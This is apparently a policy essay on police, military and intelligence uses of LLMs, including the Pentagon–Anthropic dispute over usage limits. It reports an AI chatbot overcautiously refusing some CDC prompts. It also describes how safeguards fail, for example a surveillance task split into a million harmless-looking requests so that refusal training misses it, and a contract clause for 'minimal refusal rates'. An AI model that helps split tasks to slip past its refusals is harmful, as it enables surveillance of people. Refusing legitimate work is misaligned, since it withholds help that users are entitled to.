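In January 2026 the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, listed eight inaccuracies in the report. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) attributes only one of them, the West Ham match, to Copilot. Several of the others were more serious, because they exaggerated the violence by Maccabi fans at a match in Amsterdam in 2024. For example, the report said that fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said that a Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal. It also said that 5,000 officers had been deployed, while Dutch police put the number at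 1,200.

A parliamentary inquiry later found that AI had a larger role. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The police included some of this material in a letter to the safety group on October 10, six days before the original decision.

The invented match can't have caused that decision, because it first appeared eight days later. The other AI-sourced claims could have contributed, although the force also had genuine intelligence about planned protests and threats against the Maccabi fans. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, because the police had overstated the evidence for the option they preferred. An LLM makes this easier, because someone looking for signs that a group is dangerous can quickly get a fluent answer that seems to provide them.

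Ordinary checking would have caught the West Ham error in minutes. But some of the material in the report hadn't gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence didn't help prepare it. Members of the safety group didn't challenge the police account, even though the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

The force then gave Parliament wrong information about its use of AI. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December that the error came from "social media scraping". In January he told them that the force did not use AI and had found the match through Google. He corrected this in a letter on January 12. The committee concluded that colleagues who knew about Copilot hadn't told Guildford, so he had not intentionally misled it. It also found evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. The Jewish Chronicle reported that an ethics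 panel had questioned the force about AI weeks before the error.

In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of three officers, a staff member and Guildford, who had by then left the force. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It has not yet established whether any of the five has a case to answer.

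Other British cases may prove more serious. In June 2026 a Derbyshire officer was taken off frontline duties over an allegation of using AI to create false evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026). In October the IOPC was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). Both allegations are unproven and may concern the same officer.

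### AI characters for undercover work

Police officers have long posed as children or buyers online to catch offenders. An LLM can write an undercover character's messages, which would let one officer run dozens of conversations at once. The officer sets the character's age, background and way of speaking, and the model replies to suspects by text or on social media. Investigators can then use the suspects' messages to identify them or apply for a warrant.

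In April 2025, 404 Media and WIRED used public records and company presentations to report on Overwatch, a product from the American company Massive Blue that provides AI characters. Pinal County, Arizona, had agreed to pay $360,000 for up to 50 characters, using money from a state grant against human trafficking. The company's examples included a 14-year-old boy and a "radicalized" protester.

Overwatch had not led to any known arrests in Pinal County by the summer of 2024, although the sheriff's office said it was helping with investigations. Yuma County, also in Arizona, tried it for $10,000 and didn't renew. These results are weak support for a purchase of this size, but they don't prove that the method can't work, because trafficking cases can take years.

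Such characters are easiest to defend when they wait for an adult to approach a supposed child. A fake protester is much harder to justify, because attending a protest is legal and the character could gather information on people not suspected of a crime. A model that tries to keep a conversation going might also encourage someone to plan an offence they would not otherwise have considered. A court could judge whether this was entrapment only if police kept every message and the instructions they gave the model.

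### Warrants for conversations with chatbots

Police are also starting to use people's conversations with chatbots as evidence. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known US warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. Homeland Security agents were investigating the administrator of a child-abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared two harmless prompts. The agents asked OpenAI for details of the account used to enter them. The case shows that police can get this information, though the agents may not have needed it, since they had already identified a suspect by other means.

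Prosecutors used chatbot records differently in the case of the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people in Los Angeles in January 2025. They alleged that the suspect had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. Chat records often don't show why someone asked a question, and this one could suggest guilt, an attempt to create an innocent explanation, or worry.

A warrant is an important safeguard because a judge must first find reason to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime. But a chat history can reveal far more than a list of web searches. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and these conversations generally lack the legal protection of a talk with a doctor or lawyer. A narrow warrant would limit police to certain dates or subjects instead of giving them the whole account.

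### When a company should call the police

AI companies can also report users before police ask. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that its automated systems flag conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. Human reviewers then examine the conversations and may contact police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

This process failed to prevent a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over content about violence. According to The Wall Street Journal, employees had debated whether to alert the Canadian police. The company decided that the account didn't show a credible and imminent plan, and contacted the police only after the attack.

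OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer had to name a target, a method and a time before the company would consider a referral. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts, as the attacker had done. The company said it would have reported the attacker's original account under the new rules.

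The case for reporting is strong when a trained reviewer has read specific threats. Banning a dangerous user without telling anyone protects the company's product more than the public, and police may have information that the company lacks. In Tumbler Ridge, officers had visited the attacker's home over mental-health concerns and had once removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look again, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the attack eight months later.

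The privacy objection is strongest against the scanning and the looser threshold. Unlike a warrant, which concerns a particular suspect, automated detection covers every user, and no judge reviews a company's decision to send someone's words to the police. Because real threats are rare, most flagged users will be harmless, and some will be unwell people whom a visit from armed officers could frighten or endanger. If users expect their conversations to reach the police, some with violent thoughts may stop discussing them with a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

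A reasonable policy would require human reviewers to find a specific and serious threat, even if its date is unclear, before the company reports a user, and would send the police only the relevant messages. Cases that suggest distress more than danger would go to crisis services where possible. The company would also publish how many users it reports and how many of those reports police consider useful. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a lower threshold for reporting prevents attacks or mainly sends police to the homes of people who would not have hurt anyone.

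## Limits set by AI companies and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

OpenAI can report a ChatGPT user to the police because it can read what the user types, but a company that supplies an LLM to a classified military network usually can't read what users type there. The company can still set limits on how the military uses the model, but it must rely on the military to respect most of them. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued in public, and then in two courts, over whether a supplier may insist on such limits.

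### Three ways to limit use

A usage policy is a set of rules that a company writes for a whole class of customers, stating what they may and may not do with its models. A contract term is a promise that one customer makes in a signed agreement, and neither side can change it alone. Developers build technical limits into the product by training the model to refuse certain requests or by adding software that scans requests and blocks some of them.

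The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these limits worked in Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national-security customers. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the software couldn't block anything. The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

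| Limit | What it can do on a network the company can't see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy or contract term | Let the company sue, or stop supplying new models, after a breach | The company may never learn of the breach |
| Training to refuse | Work without any action by the company, because the refusals come with the model | The model may see only one harmless-looking request at a time |
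| Monitoring or blocking software | Stop a request, if the customer runs the software and leaves blocking on | The customer controls it |

Suppose an agency buys phone-location records for a million Americans and uses a program to send the model a separate request for a description of each person's week. A contract could forbid this, but the supplier would probably find out only from a leak. Each of the million requests would look like part of an ordinary investigation. Training a model to refuse works better when the purpose is clear from a single request, such as an instruction to choose a person and attack without human approval.

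Written limits can still influence behaviour on a secret network, but they depend on the customer's own staff to invoke them. A government lawyer can cite the contract, and an employee who objects to an order can point to a specific breach.

### How companies loosened their earlier bans

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then removed that phrase but kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. By the end of the year it was working with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones.

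Meta's licence for Llama also prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national-security agencies and their contractors. By then, Chinese military researchers had built a model called ChatBIT on Llama. A company that lets anyone download a model can't monitor its use or withdraw it, so Meta's ban mainly restrained organisations that were willing to obey it.

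In 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025.

Anthropic began making exceptions for selected government agencies in 2024. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon's suppliers permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had also agreed in negotiations to remove most of the remaining restrictions. The two it kept would still have allowed nearly all the targeting work described earlier. Amodei said in June that even if US forces had used Claude in the Minab strike, they would not have crossed the company's red lines.

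### From the January order to the designation

The dispute grew out of talks in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a contract term allowing "any lawful use" of Claude. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put this language in every contract for AI services.

Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft wording for three months. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to an account of the meeting that the government didn't dispute. But he also demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal label that excludes a supplier's products from government systems on national-security grounds.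 The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

Those threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to lose. They make more sense as bargaining pressure than as an assessment of the software.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump announced the ban on its products across the federal government. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That would have barred an Army boot supplier from using Claude to write advertisements.

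Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it the following day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 9 Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues first that elected officials should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the managers of an AI company. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

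Private limits also create practical problems. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, so a supplier might interpret it more broadly than a military lawyer would. If five suppliers each wrote their own limits, staff might be able to use only some of the models for a given operation.

The Pentagon considered this uncertainty dangerous in war. Michael recalled a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but calling the company would be of little use to a commander under drone attack. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote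 that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed a brief for the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier takes on critical work and reserves control over lawful military uses of its product.

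### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that a lawful use can still be dangerous. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The purchased records described earlier are one example. The company also warned that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons decisions in which a mistake could kill someone. A developer has good reason to know this because it has seen how the model fails in testing. Amodei said the proposed limits came from that knowledge, not from a wish to second-guess military operations. The company said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

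The Pentagon denied wanting either disputed use. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

If that is so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon very little. The Pentagon could answer that terms banning what is already illegal add nothing except a chance for the supplier to interfere. But both arguments hold only if the two sides mean the same thing by surveillance and human involvement. Analysing purchased records on millions of people may be legal, and some officials might not call it surveillance. A weapon that selects its own targets after an officer launches it also has some human involvement.

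The democratic argument is a strong reason for Congress to write the limits, and for the Pentagon to choose a supplier whose terms it accepts. It is a much weaker reason to punish a company for declining a sale. Anthropic's argument about reliability is also strong, but its limits were a fragile safeguard against surveillance because the company couldn't check whether the Pentagon obeyed them, and competitive pressure had already led the industry to abandon several earlier promises.

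### The California rulings for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on March 26. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers, as Lin (2026) stated in the injunction, but it couldn't enforce the ban across the government or the wider boycott by military contractors.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims, though the judgment didn't cover every agency Anthropic had sued. The government had justified the designation with a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence showed that an installed Claude model doesn't change and that Anthropic has no technical means to access it, alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement model before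 approving it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic. The memorandum supported this partly by citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment. The government had also denied the company a hearing before imposing the penalty and skipped steps the law requires.

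Officials' later conduct supports Lin's doubts about the security threat. In April, Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using it. An agency that feared sabotage by Anthropic would probably not have used the company's model.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling for the Pentagon

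The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court exclusive authority over challenges under the second law. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war.

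On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

| | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from a 2010 defence act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
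| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest word for what they might do | "Subvert" the system | "Manipulate" the system |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

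The difference in wording explains part of the split. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without any bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority gave "manipulate" the dictionary meaning of skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief for Anthropic. Under the majority's reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to withhold a function that the Pentagon wants.

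The majority accepted that evidence showed Anthropic couldn't interfere with an installed model, but answered that the Pentagon will need newer versions, and Anthropic decides how each one behaves. Military AI systems can't remain "trapped in amber", as Katsas put it. This is a reasonable concern about a long relationship, since testing may not reveal every refusal in a new model. It doesn't support Michael's more alarming scenario of a company switching off Claude in the middle of a battle.

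At the hearing in May, both judges in the majority had stressed that such models are unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had cited the same unpredictability to argue against putting Claude in charge of weapons. Competing models are unpredictable too, so unpredictability alone can't explain why only Anthropic's were a risk.

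Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the laws doesn't explain why. Lin emphasised the memorandum's complaint about the press and Hegseth's denunciation of Anthropic's "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit emphasised that the Pentagon set a deadline for accepting a term and acted after Anthropic refused. Evidence supports both accounts. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, while anger at the company's criticism helps explain why it went so much further than ending a contract.

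### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson, dissenting, argued that the majority had read "manipulate" without regard to the words around it. The 2018 law lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson reasoned that, alongside those terms, it refers to subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. Henderson concluded that Congress didn't mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of such limits.

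The example of commercial drones supports Henderson's concern. Some manufacturers program their drones not to fly near airports. Under the majority's definitions, these manufacturers have manipulated the drones to deny a function. The Pentagon could call this a threat to national security if it considered the restriction unreasonable, though few people would.

The law also requires the Pentagon to find that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The majority applied this requirement leniently, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude separately. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

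### The petition for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the three judges or the full court. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that the Pentagon unlawfully skipped the notice Congress required.

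A week later, 17 former national-security officials, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) describes the group as bipartisan, although these three, its best-known members, all served Democratic presidents. The officials call the security rationale a pretext because the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before preparing any formal justification. They also argue that a lawful process would have examined the two capabilities Anthropic refused to provide. The Pentagon never explained why it should have a tool for mass domestic surveillance, or how it could lawfully use one.

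The officials' point about the order of events is strong because the dates are public. Their other point is less decisive, because the Pentagon says it doesn't want such a tool and objects to letting a supplier define one. They are more convincing about the ruling's importance. No other appeals court can hear challenges under this law, so only the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress could change the rule.

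The court had not decided on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are too few for a confident forecast, and a rehearing might not change the result. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, and the Pentagon has finished replacing Claude.

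### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. The company said it shared Anthropic's concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and published parts of the contract to show how it had dealt with them. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, and states that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

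A few days later, after criticism from users and employees, OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", including tracking people with purchased data. OpenAI said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

Google signed its own classified agreement in April 2026. Google hasn't published the text, but The Information reported that it allows any lawful government purpose. Under the reported wording, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement reportedly also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires it to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard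 in February, before the ban on Anthropic, and has published no comparable limits.

The table applies the three companies' terms to four possible uses. The answers are interpretations, and a court or a Pentagon lawyer might disagree.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling a million Americans from purchased phone records | Forbidden | Forbidden if deliberate | Unclear |
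| Searching foreign intercepts that happen to include Americans' messages | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Launching a drone swarm that chooses whom to attack | Forbidden | Allowed if Pentagon policy allows it | Allowed if human oversight is "appropriate" |
| Ranking targets for an officer to approve | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

OpenAI's revised surveillance term is the stronger of the two replacements because it covers purchased data, the main gap Anthropic had identified. Its weak point is the word "intentionally", because an agency could say it was looking for foreign agents and came across Americans by accident.

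Google's term is unclear because "without appropriate human oversight" could apply to weapons alone or to both weapons and surveillance. If it applies to both, the Pentagon could profile a million Americans as long as someone supervised the work. The term also uses "should not," which is weaker in a contract than "shall not" and may express an expectation instead of a duty.

Neither company's term on weapons adds much to the Pentagon's existing directive. OpenAI says its contract refers to current laws and policies, so that later changes can't weaken its limits. Even if this works, the current directive already permits some fully autonomous weapons.

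OpenAI relies on technical limits too. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve employees with security clearances. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the Pentagon's arrangement with OpenAI as "safety theater". That goes too far if the cleared employees can see how the military uses the models, which Anthropic never could. But secrecy rules would stop those employees from telling the public about a breach of the limits. Running a model only in the cloud doesn't rule out autonomous attacks either, since the model could send instructions to drones over a network.

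These safeguards could expose OpenAI to the problem Henderson described. A supplier that runs its own safety software can block a request much more directly than Anthropic could. If OpenAI used this control against the Pentagon's wishes, it could qualify as a supply-chain risk under the D.C. Circuit's definition.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon has also tried to get models to refuse fewer requests. The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, that called for "minimal refusal rates". Another document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded P00003 on February 6, 2026. OpenAI says the version with the refusal clause was an earlier draft, and that the Pentagon removed the wording at OpenAI's request.

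The evidence on that point is mixed. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later told the reporter to disregard that while the Pentagon investigated. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, so OpenAI's account may be correct. The documents are strong evidence that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

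The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to ask, because ordinary chatbots may refuse to discuss explosives, poisons or battlefield wounds, which soldiers need to understand. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners arranged access suited to the agency's work.

But a low overall refusal rate is a poor target because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose staff send a million requests, and 100 of them are clearly unlawful. The figures for the two models below are invented.

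| | Lawful requests refused | Unlawful requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 0.109% |
| Model B | 1,000 | 0 of 100 | 0.100% |

Model B has the lower refusal rate, although it is no more useful for lawful work and would help with every unlawful request. A contract could avoid this by setting a low target for refusals of lawful requests and a high target for refusals of unlawful ones. The Pentagon and the supplier could agree on test questions for both kinds of request before the model reached a classified network. After that, the supplier may be unable to check what the model refuses.

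## Whether coercive uses arrive before broad benefits

One example of the timing concern is a government putting a model on a secret network before outsiders can test which requests it refuses. People who share the concern don't all fear the same thing. Some think armed forces, intelligence services and police will get LLMs before ordinary people do. Others think coercive uses will take hold before the benefits are widely shared, or before adequate safeguards exist.

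The claim that coercive uses arrive before broad benefits needs separate evidence from the claim that they arrive before rules to govern them. A police force that adopts a report-writing tool two years after schoolchildren started using chatbots didn't get the technology first, but it may still have no rule about keeping the tool's drafts.

### Early versions of the concern

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who built the first chatbot, argued in a 1976 book that researchers should avoid speech recognition. According to a lecture from the University of St Andrews, Weizenbaum thought the technology might cost too much even for a large hospital, while the Navy might use it to control ships and others might use it to monitor telephones. Intelligence services now transcribe phone calls by machine. But Weizenbaum was wrong about the cost, because machine transcription costs half a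 cent per minute, which a hospital can afford.

The first major reports on LLMs predicted coercive uses but did not say they would come before other uses. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, listed surveillance and censorship among 21 risks. They gave the example of a user who asks a model to flag any text that criticises the government. They labelled this risk "anticipated" because they had not yet seen it happen.

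That label is now out of date. The leaked Chinese prompt for sorting news closely resembles the 2021 example. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) also reports that ChatGPT behaved in high-risk ways in surveillance tasks such as combining data on many people, scoring individuals and generating alerts.

In *What's in the Chatterbox?* (2022), Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues expected developers to build LLMs quickly into established institutions such as law enforcement. They also expected the models to widen global inequality, because most of the training text was in English.

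Many AI researchers share both worries. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports how much concern 1,345 of them thought various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. 73 percent said that rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent said the same of AI worsening inequality by benefiting some people disproportionately. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44 percent must have held both concerns. The survey didn't cover which would happen first, and a respondent could be concerned about something unlikely because it would be disastrous.

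### What came first

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and said a year later that 100 million people were using it every week. Microsoft's isolated version of GPT-4, the earliest publicly known LLM on a top-secret network, went live about 17 months after ChatGPT's release. The first reported use of an LLM in a combat operation was in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, more than three years after the release.

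Researchers also measured benefits early. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and let a random half use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40 percent and raised the quality of their work by 18 percent. In December 2023 a Google DeepMind team published new results in pure mathematics found with an LLM, and AI systems have since proved much harder results.

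| Year | Civilian use and measured benefits | Military, surveillance and police use |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ChatGPT opens to the public | None publicly known for ChatGPT-class models |
| 2023 | Faster writing in an experiment; 100 million weekly ChatGPT users | CIA chat service for unclassified work; Shanghai prosecutors start training LLMs |
| 2024 | Students in Nigeria learn more with an AI tutor | GPT-4 on a top-secret network; Draft One for police reports; Claude on secret networks |
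| 2025 | Clinics in Nairobi report fewer medical errors | Chinese police bureaus adopt DeepSeek; GenAI.mil opens |
| 2026 | More than a billion people use AI | Reported use in Venezuela and in the Iran war |

This record is strong evidence against the claim that security agencies got LLMs first. An agency may have secretly used one before the public dates, but it would have been first only if it did so before November 2022, and the models available before then were much weaker.

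Starting the comparison with ChatGPT favours the civilian side, because ChatGPT was a consumer product. Older language software was already processing intercepted Russian radio messages in Ukraine in spring 2022. But civilians were also using older language models. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that programmers had a coding assistant based on GPT-3, and that social networks used language models to detect up to 95 percent of the hate speech they removed. A classifier that finds hate speech can also find dissent, so the harmless and coercive uses developed together.

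### How widely people share the benefits

A billion users is about one person in eight, but using a chatbot doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their time on average, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours by 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, so the effect may now be larger. Still, the difference between 40 percent on one writing task and 3 percent of a working week shows how much a gain can shrink when people have many other things to do.

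The health evidence is promising but narrow. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an LLM that warned them of possible mistakes made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. But their patients didn't report significantly better recoveries, and OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study.

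De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested six weeks of after-school lessons with an LLM in Benin City, Nigeria. Students who took the lessons scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But these students also got extra lessons and a teacher's guidance, so the LLM may not have caused the whole gain.

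*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers one explanation for the slow spread of such benefits. It separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption, and the later stage when people and organisations adapt to them. As the technology publisher O'Reilly summarises their view, the speed of change depends on the pace of adoption, not invention. An LLM can summarise a patient's history in seconds, but a hospital must first connect it to the records, decide who is liable for errors and retrain its staff.

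Most of the billion users gained in four years are early adopters who needed only a phone, so this growth doesn't refute the account. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't consider slow progress inevitable. They reject technological determinism and stress the role of institutions, in a passage that *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes to criticise them. A health service could therefore speed up benefits by changing its own rules.

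Medicine also has physical limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that very powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. But cells take time to grow, animal experiments can take months and human trials often take years. Trials of drugs that barely work need many patients, because researchers have to distinguish a small effect from chance. Regulators can approve a very effective treatment much faster, as they did with the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which they approved in nine months.

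This is a forecast by the head of a company that sells AI. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) observes that developers use such extreme benefits to justify the risks. Carlini, who also works at Anthropic, doesn't know whether the benefits will outweigh the harms.

The claim that coercive uses came before widely shared benefits has moderate support. The bombing of Iran, with an LLM in the targeting software, came before most people had received better medical care or schooling because of LLMs. But many people benefit in smaller ways, such as getting a letter translated, and few studies measure these benefits. The order of events also doesn't show that military use delayed medical uses.

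Wider access to models may give people more convenience than power. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, borrows George Orwell's distinction between tanks, which favour despots because they are expensive and complex, and muskets, which favour ordinary people. Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, thought LLMs looked like tanks in 2022 but now sees reasons for hope in small, open models that people can run themselves. Police can also run open models such as DeepSeek without any company seeing what they do, and they have surveillance cameras, records and powers of arrest that citizens using the same model lack.

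### Whether security agencies adopt faster

The concern that coercive uses will arrive first usually rests on the premise that security agencies adopt technology faster because they have money, secrecy and few market tests. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) explains the reasons in detail. Hospitals move cautiously because a doctor who relies on an unproven tool may face a lawsuit. The Pentagon, by contrast, could sign four parallel AI contracts worth up to $200 million each and leave taxpayers to cover the loss if any failed. If a system fails when used in an attack, civilians near the target could be hurt or killed.

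Secrecy makes failures harder to find, because outsiders can't check a classified target list the way a judge can catch a legal precedent that a chatbot invented. Armed forces also fear that a rival will move first. The Pentagon's AI strategy says that "speed wins" and orders officials to review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point writing in a personal capacity, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor treat military AI as an exception to their account.

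*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes a military that is much slower to change. The Army, for example, began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and adopted the final version in 2025. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight kinds of barrier to AI adoption, including slow procurement, resistance to change and poor data. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said the service's data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled.

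One official told Vincent that the same work took four hours on government systems and 20 minutes at home with a consumer subscription to Claude, and that the Pentagon should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". This is one person's estimate about an unclassified system, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the military always gets the best technology first.

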